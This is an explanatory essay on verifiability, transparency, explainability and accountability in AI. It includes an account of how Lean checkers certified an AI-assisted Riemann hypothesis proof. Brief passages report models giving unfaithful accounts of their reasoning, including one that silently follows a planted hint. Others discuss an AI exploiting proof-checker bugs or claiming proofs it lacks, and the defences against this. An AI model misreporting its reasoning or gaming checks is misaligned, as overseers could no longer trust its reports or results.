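# Verifiability and transparency as design norms for advanced AI

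## What each norm asks of an AI system

Verifiability, transparency, explainability and accountability are four norms that engineers, lawmakers and philosophers apply to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. All four address the difficulty that people act on the output of systems whose workings they cannot follow. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) trace this difficulty to a change in how people build AI. The first commercially viable systems, known as expert systems, held their knowledge as logical symbols, and a person could follow the reasoning from the facts to the conclusion. A neural network, the kind of system that dominates today, holds millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the outputs fit the data. Such a system is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how it reaches its outputs even with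 full access to its code and weights.

The four norms address separate parts of a disagreement over whether it matters that people cannot see how an opaque AI system arrives at its advice. It may not matter if they can check that the advice is good. But it may still matter a great deal, because some advice is hard to check and a system that has given good answers could later give bad ones.

When a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans, an applicant it turns down might ask whether the decision was right, meaning that she would have defaulted. She is asking for verifiability. An answer, or a claim about a system, is verifiable if someone other than its maker can check whether it is right. If she asks to see how the network works or what data the bank trained it on, she is asking for transparency, which means that a system's inner workings, training or operation are open to inspection.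 If she asks why the network refused her in particular, she is asking for explainability, the ability to give people an understandable account of why a system produced a given output. If she asks who at the bank must defend the decision, and to whom, she is asking for accountability, an arrangement in which someone must answer for a system's decisions to a body that can judge them and impose consequences.

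The bank could meet any of these demands in a hollow way.

| Norm | Question | What someone must supply | Who checks | Met in form only when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Is this answer, or this claim about the system, right? | The answer and something to test it against, such as a proof, a source or a measurement | Anyone but the maker who has the skill and time | The answer cites a source that does not support it, or that nobody can obtain |
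| Transparency | How does the system work, and how did its maker train and run it? | Code, weights, training data, operating records | Engineers, auditors, outside researchers | The maker publishes everything and nobody can make sense of it |
| Explainability | Why did the system produce this output? | An account that its recipient can understand | The recipient, for clarity; experimenters, for accuracy | The account reads well and omits what drove the output |
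| Accountability | Who answers for the decision, and to whom? | A responsible person or organisation, with reasons | A court, regulator, parliament or other body with power to act | The person who answers had no control, or the body has no power |

Other writers distinguish these norms differently. A draft taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2021), links transparency to whether a system's output is enough to evaluate compliance, which is close to verifiability. A recital of the European Union's AI Act, quoted in the commentary *Transparency Obligations*, includes explainability in transparency, along with making people aware that they are dealing with a machine.

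Transparency is probably the easiest of the four norms to satisfy nominally. Heartbleed, a security flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, entered the code in 2011. Anyone could read the code, thousands of skilled programmers worked with it regularly, and hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on it. Yet, as boyd (2016) points out in *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, nobody identified the flaw until 2014. This happened even though people write code for other people to read. boyd adds that the algorithm behind a personalised news feed reveals nothing without the data of all its users, which the company cannot publish without violating their privacy.

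### An answer, or the system that gave it

In the question "Can we verify it?", "it" could mean an AI system or a specific piece of its advice. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) applies verifiability to the advice and transparency to the system. In the paper's fact-checking experiment, an AI system splits a claim about a trade treaty into three smaller facts and retrieves documents for each. A user can then check the advice by reading the documents and deciding whether the system judged each fact correctly.

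Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, focus on what developers claim about their systems and their own conduct. They call a claim verifiable if it is precise enough to be false and if evidence and argument can bear on how likely it is to be true. A promise to follow a stated protocol for using data meets that standard, since an auditor could compare the protocol with the records. They also list a promise to act in society's interests as a typical claim, but it hardly meets the standard. They borrow a scheme from the nuclear and aviation industries that separates the claim, the evidence (such as test results or the design itself) and the argument that links the two. This scheme rarely provides certainty, and they concede that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

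Verifying an AI system's answers does not verify claims about the system or its maker, or vice versa. A chatbot can answer correctly even if its maker failed to keep the user's data private, and a system that passed every audit can still get the next question wrong. A claim about a system can also become checkable while the system stays closed. For example, a company can use cryptography to prove that it followed a procedure without revealing the procedure.

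### Finding is harder than checking, sometimes

Verifiability appeals to people who worry about advanced AI because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. For example, finding the two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633 takes 24 divisions if the primes are tried in order, starting from 2. Checking that 8,633 = 89 × 97 takes one multiplication, whether the answer came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or an opaque machine. The gap widens quickly for larger numbers. Doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work of long multiplication but squares the range of divisors to search, though cleverer search methods do better. Mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line can likewise take far less work to check than to find.

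Much advice can't be fully verified before someone has to act on it. Suppose a model advises a town not to build a school because it predicts that the number of children there will fall by a fifth over ten years. An official can check the birth figures and the arithmetic, but nobody can establish whether the forecast is right until the ten years are over, when the town will already have made its decision. Even then, the outcome won't prove whether the forecast was sensible, because luck can make a sensible forecast wrong or a foolish one right.

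Computer scientists describe checking as an exchange between a prover, who offers an answer with support for it, and a verifier, usually the weaker party, who decides whether to accept it. The check is complete if the verifier accepts true claims that come with proper support, and sound if the verifier rejects false claims however the prover argues for them. Multiplying proposed factors of 8,633 to check them is both complete and sound, because the right factors always pass and wrong ones, such as 87 and 99, always fail. Neither property is enough alone, since a verifier who accepts everything is complete and one who rejects everything is sound. When a person checks a long argument by a capable AI, soundness is the greater worry, because the AI may produce a wrong argument in which the person can find no fault.

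### Why a good explanation may be untrue

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced an answer. An explanation can give good reasons for the answer and still be unfaithful.

For *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers looked inside one of the company's Claude models as it added 36 and 59. They found two paths running in parallel, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method gives the right answer, but the model hadn't used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

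Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes how the model decides. They argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations than without does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, even though the highlights would tell them nothing true about how the model decides. An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it shows what makes a decision correct, which is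 a separate property called justifiability.

What would a faithful account have to contain? Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers:

- The stated steps matter to the answer, so that replacing one with its opposite would make a difference.
- The answer depends on those steps, and not on something else.
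- The account discloses every critical cause.
- The steps meet the standards of correct reasoning.

They call the last two completeness and soundness, but these names are unfortunate because neither norm has to do with provers and verifiers. They are also only loosely committed to soundness, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully. In their example of a failure, a model correctly adds the sides of a triangle, 5, 12 and 13, to get 30. If a note in the prompt says the sum is 32, the model may switch to 32 without mentioning the note.

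That example also suggests that we can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the output changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did this with Gemma-3-27B, a Google model that misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min" that it did not use as a maximum and a minimum. To test whether those names misled the model, they changed them to "a" and "b", and the error occurred once in 30 attempts. The experiment supports a claim about which feature of the prompt mattered, but Karvonen and colleagues note that it does not describe the computation inside the model.

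A test of faithfulness must be one that an explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites methods that produce the same explanation even after the model's weights are randomised, and so explain nothing about the model. But researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness. They rely on indirect tests with different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem because the results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is unattainable because any explanation simplifies, and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

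### Answering to someone

A bank could publish its model, explain every refusal faithfully and still ignore every complaint. Accountability would prevent this. Much of the writing on accountable AI starts from Bovens's definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the government of the European Union. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences, including informal ones such as a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose any consequences, but if it is impossible for the actor to face them, the actor is merely sharing information.

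Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds all the parts of accountability in Clause 61 of Magna Carta, the charter that bound the king of England in 1215. The barons were to elect twenty-five of their number. Any four of these could bring an offence before the king and claim redress, and the whole group could enforce the charter by arms. Kun argues that accountability requires a sanction, and that users of AI today are in roughly the same position as the barons before 1215.

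Transparency helps a forum but cannot replace it, because information published to everyone does not oblige anyone in particular to look at it or reply. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) contrasts transparency, "see for yourself how it works", with accountability, "let me tell you how it works, and why".

Hollow accountability is fairly common in government. A public office may buy software that reflects its designer's own priorities. Citizens can question the official who uses it but have no claim on the designer, and *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) calls this kind of accountability formal rather than substantial. An actor may also answer to the wrong people. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) cites the World Bank, which is highly accountable to the governments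 that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Lechterman also sees a deeper limit, which is that those who hold an actor to account can only judge its conduct against a standard, so accountability cannot settle disagreements about what AI ought to do.

Accountability also applies at a different time from verifiability. Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish a trustworthy system, which gives a user good reason to accept its output as correct, from an accountable one, which lets the user assign blame if the output turns out to be wrong. For the ten-year forecast, assigning blame may be the only option.

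### Questions fixed in advance and questions found by looking

In *Verification and transparency*, AI safety researcher Daniel Filan argues that verifying software and making it transparent are closely related. To verify a system, someone states a property beforehand and uses a program to prove or disprove that the system has it. The property might be that an image classifier keeps giving the same labels when its pictures change slightly. To make a system transparent, someone supplies an artefact, such as the source code or a display of what each neuron in a network reacts to. Readers can use the artefact to settle many questions, including some that nobody had thought of. They notice something, check it, and use the result to decide where to look next.

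Verifiability and transparency can support each other. Access to source code makes a system's properties easier to prove, and proving many properties helps people understand the system, much as a mathematics textbook teaches readers about an object by proving a series of theorems about it. Some tools serve both norms, such as the declarations in many programming languages that state what kind of data each function takes and returns. The compiler uses them to rule out certain errors, and human readers use them to see what the function is for.

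A commenter on Filan's post objected that type checking can also reject programs that would never go wrong. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, and perform an illegal operation, such as dividing one piece of text by another, only if it finds one. If the hypothesis is true, the search runs forever and the program never performs the illegal operation, but a compiler that checks types still rejects the program. Filan accepted the point but replied that ruling out malformed programs is often exactly what one wants.

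Another commenter concluded that stronger verification removes the need for more transparency. That seems right for the properties somebody thought to specify. But a classifier proven stable under small changes could still have learned to recognise cows by the grass around them. The proof would not reveal this, while a person looking at what the network reacts to might notice it. *Transparency in safety-critical systems* describes a similar, common view that testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, and that being able to inspect it allows further checks. On this view, however, many of AI's most useful methods are among its least transparent.

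Everyday life has examples of all four combinations. A restaurant bill that lists each dish and its price is both verifiable and transparent, because the diner can see where the total comes from and add it up again. If a stranger tells a traveller the code to her locked suitcase, his answer is verifiable but not transparent, because she can try it on the lock but can't see how he knew it. A pension forecast in a spreadsheet with visible formulas is transparent but not verifiable, since no one can check today what the fund will be worth in thirty years. A dating app's rating of two strangers as an 87 per cent match is neither, because the company keeps the formula secret and nothing that happens on the date could show that 87 was the right number.

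## The Riemann hypothesis proof: checked by computer, not yet understood

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, without a paper explaining it. The next day the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody could explain the whole argument when the proof came out, and Alpöge admitted he had not mastered large parts of it himself.

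The hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard formula estimates about 78,628, 130 too many. The hypothesis implies that as we count primes up to larger numbers, the formula's error grows hardly faster than the square root of those numbers. For one million, the error can be at most about 550. Alpöge's code also proves a generalised version, which covers the primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37.

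Alpöge first said the paper was missing because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the press repeated the number. A few days later he called it a joke. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026) that he apologised but stood by the proof. He also said that Claude really had produced that many pages, but that they were far too bloated to serve as a proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages without giving a source. Alpöge never published the pages, so readers had to take his word for the page count, but they did not have to do so for the proof, because it had been checked by computer.

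### What a proof assistant does

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" or "text" in a programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking types, as many compilers do. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, it unfolds the definitions of 2, 4 and addition until both sides become the same expression, the number four steps after zero. Longer proofs combine such steps with theorems that Lean has already checked.

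People and AI models rarely write out every step of a Lean proof. They call tactics, which are small programs that search for the missing steps, and a small core of Lean called the kernel then checks the finished proof against a fixed set of logical rules. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that if the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, regardless of how anyone found the proof. A faulty tactic may produce an invalid proof, and an AI may claim a proof it doesn't have, but a kernel that works properly will reject both.

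This is an unusually good position for a verifier. Checking the proof this way requires no insight into number theory, and the kernel applies its rules equally strictly to every line.

### Buzzard's four questions

The words "Lean accepts it" can still mislead. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on formal proofs, published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. Torres (2026) summarises them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*:

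- Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about where the zeta function equals zero. If someone defined the zeta function in Lean so that it always equals 1, it would have no zeros, and Lean would accept a one-line proof that all of them lie where Riemann expected. That proof would be valid but worthless, because it wouldn't be about the real zeta function.

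Alpöge used a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib instead of writing his own. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. In ordinary notation, the statement is roughly that for every complex number $s$, if $\zeta(s) = 0$, and $s$ is not one of $-2, -4, -6, \ldots$, and $s \neq 1$, then the real part of $s$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

The two exceptions show how much care such a statement takes. The negative even numbers are long-known zeros that do not lie on the line, so the statement would be false if it included them. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there and the statement excludes that point. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement and its definitions before the proof existed, and Maier reports that people read the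 definitions by hand again after the release.

Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. One of them, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein, describes his check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). He compiled all 175,187 files on servers at the University of Waterloo and published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the run. He ran the check with Claude Code, a programming tool built on Claude, which is less worrying because others also checked the proof.

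Compiling is a weak test by itself because Lean code still compiles, with a warning, when authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. According to Maier, volunteers searched the files for this placeholder and for added axioms and found neither.

An author could redefine a key term somewhere in the 17 million lines and then prove a theorem that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis. To rule this out, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate file that contains just the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, Comparator and the comparison mode of a checker called con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matches the statement in that file.

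An author could also cheat by assuming the hypothesis as an axiom and "deriving" it in one step. Rubinstein found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which ordinary mathematics in Lean routinely uses.

If Lean's kernel had a bug, a capable AI trained to get proofs accepted might learn to exploit it. The communities therefore exported the proof as inert data, so that no malicious code in the files could interfere with the checking. They then ran it through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. A trick that works on one would probably fail on the others. One of them, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors. Two more, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that the set theory behind that formal proof is sound.

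Some of the longest runs had not finished when the communities announced their verdict. According to Maier, the kernel stages of the main Comparator run were still going on 22 November, and Buzzard was waiting for that run. Three days later Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein's full Comparator run on the short version took five hours, and all six kernels accepted the proof.

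### What people still had to judge

People had to judge whether a few lines of Lean, and the definitions they rely on, correctly state Riemann's hypothesis. No program could settle this, because Riemann didn't state it in Lean. People also had to trust the axioms, the checkers and the machines that ran them, though so many independent runs make a shared fault very unlikely. They didn't need to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading the day before the announcement.

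A second route to the result makes the judgement about the definitions easier. In 1984 Guy Robin showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about sums of divisors. For every whole number $n$ above 5,040,

$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \ln \ln n,$$

where $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of all the divisors of $n$ and $e^{\gamma}$ is about 1.781. The divisors of 10,080, for instance, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,877. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to obtain Robin's inequality, and that the combined result passed a full Comparator run. Somebody who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can therefore read a statement that contains no zeta function at all. A faulty definition would hardly have led to the right inequality.

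Choosing the statement was a small task compared with checking 17 million lines, but all the work depended on it. The people who wrote the statement had no stake in this proof, which also helped. If Claude had written both the statement and the proof, the judges would have had to examine the statement much more suspiciously.

### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that certainty is only part of what mathematicians want from a proof. For most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and other mathematicians could then learn these ideas and use them elsewhere. Readers could also, in principle, go through the proof themselves instead of taking someone else's word for the theorem. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a proof must be intelligible and shareable, and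 that 17 million lines of Lean are neither.

De Toffoli and Duede concede that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. According to the usual explanation, mathematicians can still rely on these proofs because someone could, in principle, write them out in full formal detail. On this view, a readable proof is an approximation of an ideal formal one. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of AI-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal.

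Their point about relying on someone else's word seems the weaker one here. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks. This means trusting some programs, but a mathematician who reads a long paper also trusts the papers it cites and her own attention throughout. The point about ideas is stronger, because knowing that a theorem is true isn't enough to tell which parts of its proof might solve another problem. Mathematicians had also hoped to learn something from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about why the primes behave as they do.

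Still, "empty" goes too far. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis is true, and they no longer depend on an unproved assumption, whether or not anyone can explain the proof.

In Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, but he also expected mathematicians to be dissatisfied and to need years to distil the ideas. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranks three new AI-assisted results by how "digested", or well understood, they are. A result on the Euler equations of fluid flow ranks first, with a human-readable proof. A result on the related Navier–Stokes equations ranks second, because its strategy is clear but its paper needs proper writing. The Riemann proof ranks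 last. Tao expected its digestion to take some time, but thought it would help that there was a human author to ask.

Tao's concern about losing the ideas predates this proof. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, discusses an interview in which Tao valued the slow process of discovery, including its dead ends, because it teaches mathematicians about the mathematics around a problem. They miss this if an AI gives them only the answer. In *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026), posted a month before Alpöge's release, Tao was already looking for ways to use AI that increase human understanding instead of replacing it.

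Some of the map now exists. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components, and its outline is simple enough to follow:

1. An estimate from number theory shows that certain sums over the primes stay below a ceiling on arbitrarily late stretches of numbers.
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would force such a sum above the ceiling somewhere in those stretches, so no such zero exists.
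3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each nontrivial zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so there are none on the left either. All the nontrivial zeros must lie on the line.

Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the estimate, which takes long chains of constructions called theta lifts, along with tools from many other parts of number theory. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of AI models, reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses but does not fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the rest of the proof but also leaves a crucial arithmetic bound unproved. A Google employee used the company's Gemini model to write a 43-page account in ordinary mathematical language, but Lausson (2026) noted in *De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages* that no mathematician had yet reviewed it.

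These gaps are in the explanations and cast no doubt on the theorem. They show that openness did not make the proof intelligible. Alpöge published every line, but without comments to guide a reader. The rules for the million-dollar prize on the problem also give people time to understand the proof. According to 自由時報, the Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a solution only after it has been in print in a qualifying publication for two years and has won general acceptance among mathematicians.

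### Readable proofs, with and without a computer check

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, another proof of the hypothesis appeared. Allard (2026) reports in *L'humain contre-attaque sur l'hypothèse de Riemann* that Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, a young researcher at Stanford who had written it without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had already been reading it for months.

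Masullo's draft offers what De Toffoli and Duede ask for, an argument in human language that experts can discuss. But according to Torres, about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo says the draft is far from ready. It may still contain valuable ideas, and Masullo may be able to repair it. For now, though, a mathematician who needs to know whether the hypothesis is true can rely on the computer-checked proof, which she can't read, but not on Masullo's draft.

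Mathematicians don't have to make this choice in general. The result on the Euler equations that Tao ranks as the most digested has both a readable proof and a formal version in Lean. The equations describe a fluid that has no internal friction and can't be compressed, and the theorem says that a smooth flow can break down after a finite time even if no outside force acts on it. Alpöge and two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, wrote the readable proof with heavy AI assistance.

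A formal proof verifies the argument in a readable paper only if the two contain the same argument. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), on another result about fluid flow that OpenAI had released both as a written proof and in Lean. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. In such a case, the Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but no computer has checked the argument that people study. Experts can compare the two versions line by line if the paper is short. With 250,000 pages, or even 940, they would need help, probably from another AI.

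### Advice without a formal statement

Lean could settle the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had already agreed on exactly what it states. Most people who ask an AI for advice have no such agreement. Suppose a hospital has an AI schedule its nurses. A computer can check that every ward has three nurses at night and that nobody works more than five nights in a row. It can't check that the schedule is fair until someone defines fairness, and some of the nurses may reject the definition.

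Even simple requirements are easy to get wrong. A programmer who wants a program to sort a list might require that no item in the output be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The programmer must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. The mistake is obvious here, but a requirement such as "the patient recovers" or "the new road reduces congestion" has many more that are harder to notice.

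AI will probably improve fastest where computers can check its answers, because developers can automatically reward a model for each correct answer. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. If so, people will be tempted to replace the question they care about with one that a computer can check. For example, the hospital might get a schedule that obeys every rule even though half the nurses hate it.

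Schliesser argues that skilled people will remain necessary, partly for this reason. Writing in March 2026, he called an answer fragile if nobody can survey the steps that led to it, and said that at the frontier of research an expert has to check it. He expected such checks to become harder as AI solves the easier problems and people understand less of the surrounding field. Building machines to do the checking would not remove the difficulty, because someone must maintain and repair them. The Riemann proof counts partly against his view, since no expert followed its steps and the answer is as solid as any in mathematics. But experts had spent many years writing the definitions and building the checkers before anyone needed them for this proof, and medicine and town planning have no comparable definitions or checkers.

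### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend formal checking to AI systems that act in the physical world. The best-known proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They would surround an AI system with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
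- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a one-in-a-million limit on the chance of an unacceptable effect. The AI can also stay opaque, as Claude did, because the proof concerns the system's behavior, not its internal workings.

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam whose reservoir has a surface of one square kilometre. In the world model, at most 300 cubic metres of water flow in each second and the open gates release 400. The specification is that water must never spill over the top. The verifier can prove that a controller is safe if it opens the gates fully whenever the water comes within a metre of the top, because the reservoir's volume then shrinks by at least 100 cubic metres a second and its level falls by at least 36 centimetres an hour. The proof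 holds whether an engineer or a neural network designed the controller.

But the proof applies only to the model. If a gate jams, or a storm brings in 500 cubic metres a second, the dam may overflow even though the proof contains no mistake. In 1963 a mountainside slid into the reservoir behind the Vajont dam in Italy and pushed a huge wave over the top, killing about 2,000 people. A model of rain, rivers and gates would not have included a landslide. The specification is also incomplete, since it doesn't cover the villages downstream, which a controller could flood by opening the gates too suddenly.

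The main criticism of the proposal is that proofs deal with symbols, so a proof about the physical world can be no better than the model that connects the symbols to the world. Andrew Dickson makes this argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He thinks nobody has a good enough model for the dangers that worry people most, or is likely to get one soon. Proving that a new strand of DNA can't harm anyone, for instance, would require a far more detailed model of the human body than biologists have. It would also require accurate measurements of the model's starting conditions, which are often impossible to obtain.

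Supporters can reply that a useful model needn't be exact. Engineers can build in a margin, such as an inflow twice as large as any on record, and prove that the controller handles everything within it. They can also watch for signs that the model has failed, such as water rising faster than it allows, and switch to a simple backup. These measures would help with the storm and the jammed gate, but would do little about a danger that nobody had imagined or one that leaves no time to switch. A capable AI that searches for unusual plans may also be more likely than an engineer to move outside the conditions that the model describes well.

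The approach looks most promising where people built the environment themselves. A computer chip or an encryption protocol comes with a precise description, which can serve as most of the world model. Software is also a good candidate, though its specification can be incomplete. For example, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that its output be sorted. For a dam, the model is rougher, but engineers have long experience of where it fails. For a patient or a town, the model would itself be a disputed theory, and anyone relying on the proof would first have to read that theory and decide whether to believe it. The world model would therefore have to be understandable to people, even if the AI that proposes the plan remained opaque.

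## Why explanations rarely help people catch wrong AI advice

Most AI advice comes without a proof, so the person who receives it has to judge it herself. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations rarely help her notice bad reasons and reject the advice, although developers have long hoped they would. They say that most explanations describe how the system reached its answer but don't show whether the answer is right. In their view, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice.

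Their main example is a maze. Suppose an AI reports that the maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person can either believe the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can trace it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall. Suppose instead that an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the sentences that most influenced it, which praise the special effects. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. To find that out, she has to read the rest of the review, as she would have without the AI.

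Most of the explanations that researchers have tested resemble the highlights, showing which features of a case counted most, such as a loan applicant's income. This can occasionally expose a mistake. For example, a doctor should worry if a system that diagnoses lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because an AI often gives a wrong answer for a plausible reason. Even when the reason is bad, the answer may still be right, so the doctor has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

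Verification can also be partial. A drawn path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way through. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them hardly helps. Fok and Weld conjecture that seeing a proposed shortest path to each exit would help people, though people would still have to trust that no shorter paths exist.

The goal is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Even an AI that is usually wrong is useful if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine a person, Avery, who sorts pictures into a thousand categories and gets 80 per cent right, while the AI gets only 10 per cent right. If Avery can always tell when the AI is right, Avery can accept those answers and do the rest alone, for an expected accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 per cent.

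Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. That happened in three of the other 24, but in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. This pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

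### When is it sensible to follow an AI?

Researchers usually count two mistakes in how people use advice: accepting wrong advice (overreliance) and rejecting right advice (underreliance). Fok and Weld call this standard outcome-graded reliance and object to it with an example about loans. Two people with identical details apply to a bank, and the AI predicts that both will repay. One repays and the other defaults. By this standard, the loan officer was right to follow the AI about the borrower who repaid and wrong to follow it about the one who defaulted, although nobody could have told them apart.

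They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts a person's reliance on an AI as appropriate if she follows it whenever she can expect it to do better than she would. Her expectation may rest on the AI's past record or on the case in front of her. Photographers, for example, trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it errs. The past record alone can't produce complementary performance, because a person who went only by that record would either always follow the AI or always follow her own judgment.

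This matters for interpreting the experiments, which mostly measure overreliance by outcome. Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time on questions that a person would get right half the time. If she always follows it, she is acting sensibly, yet her overreliance is 100 per cent because she accepts every wrong answer. Judging by outcome is still fairer for maze tasks than for loan decisions, because the loan officer could not have foreseen the default, whereas someone who accepts a path through a wall has missed a visible error.

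### More persuasive, right or wrong

In many early experiments, explanations seemed to help because they led people to follow an AI that was far more accurate than they were. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, cite an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 51 per cent of the time and the AI alone 87 per cent. Together they were right 75 per cent of the time, so leaving the people out would have given better results.

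Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

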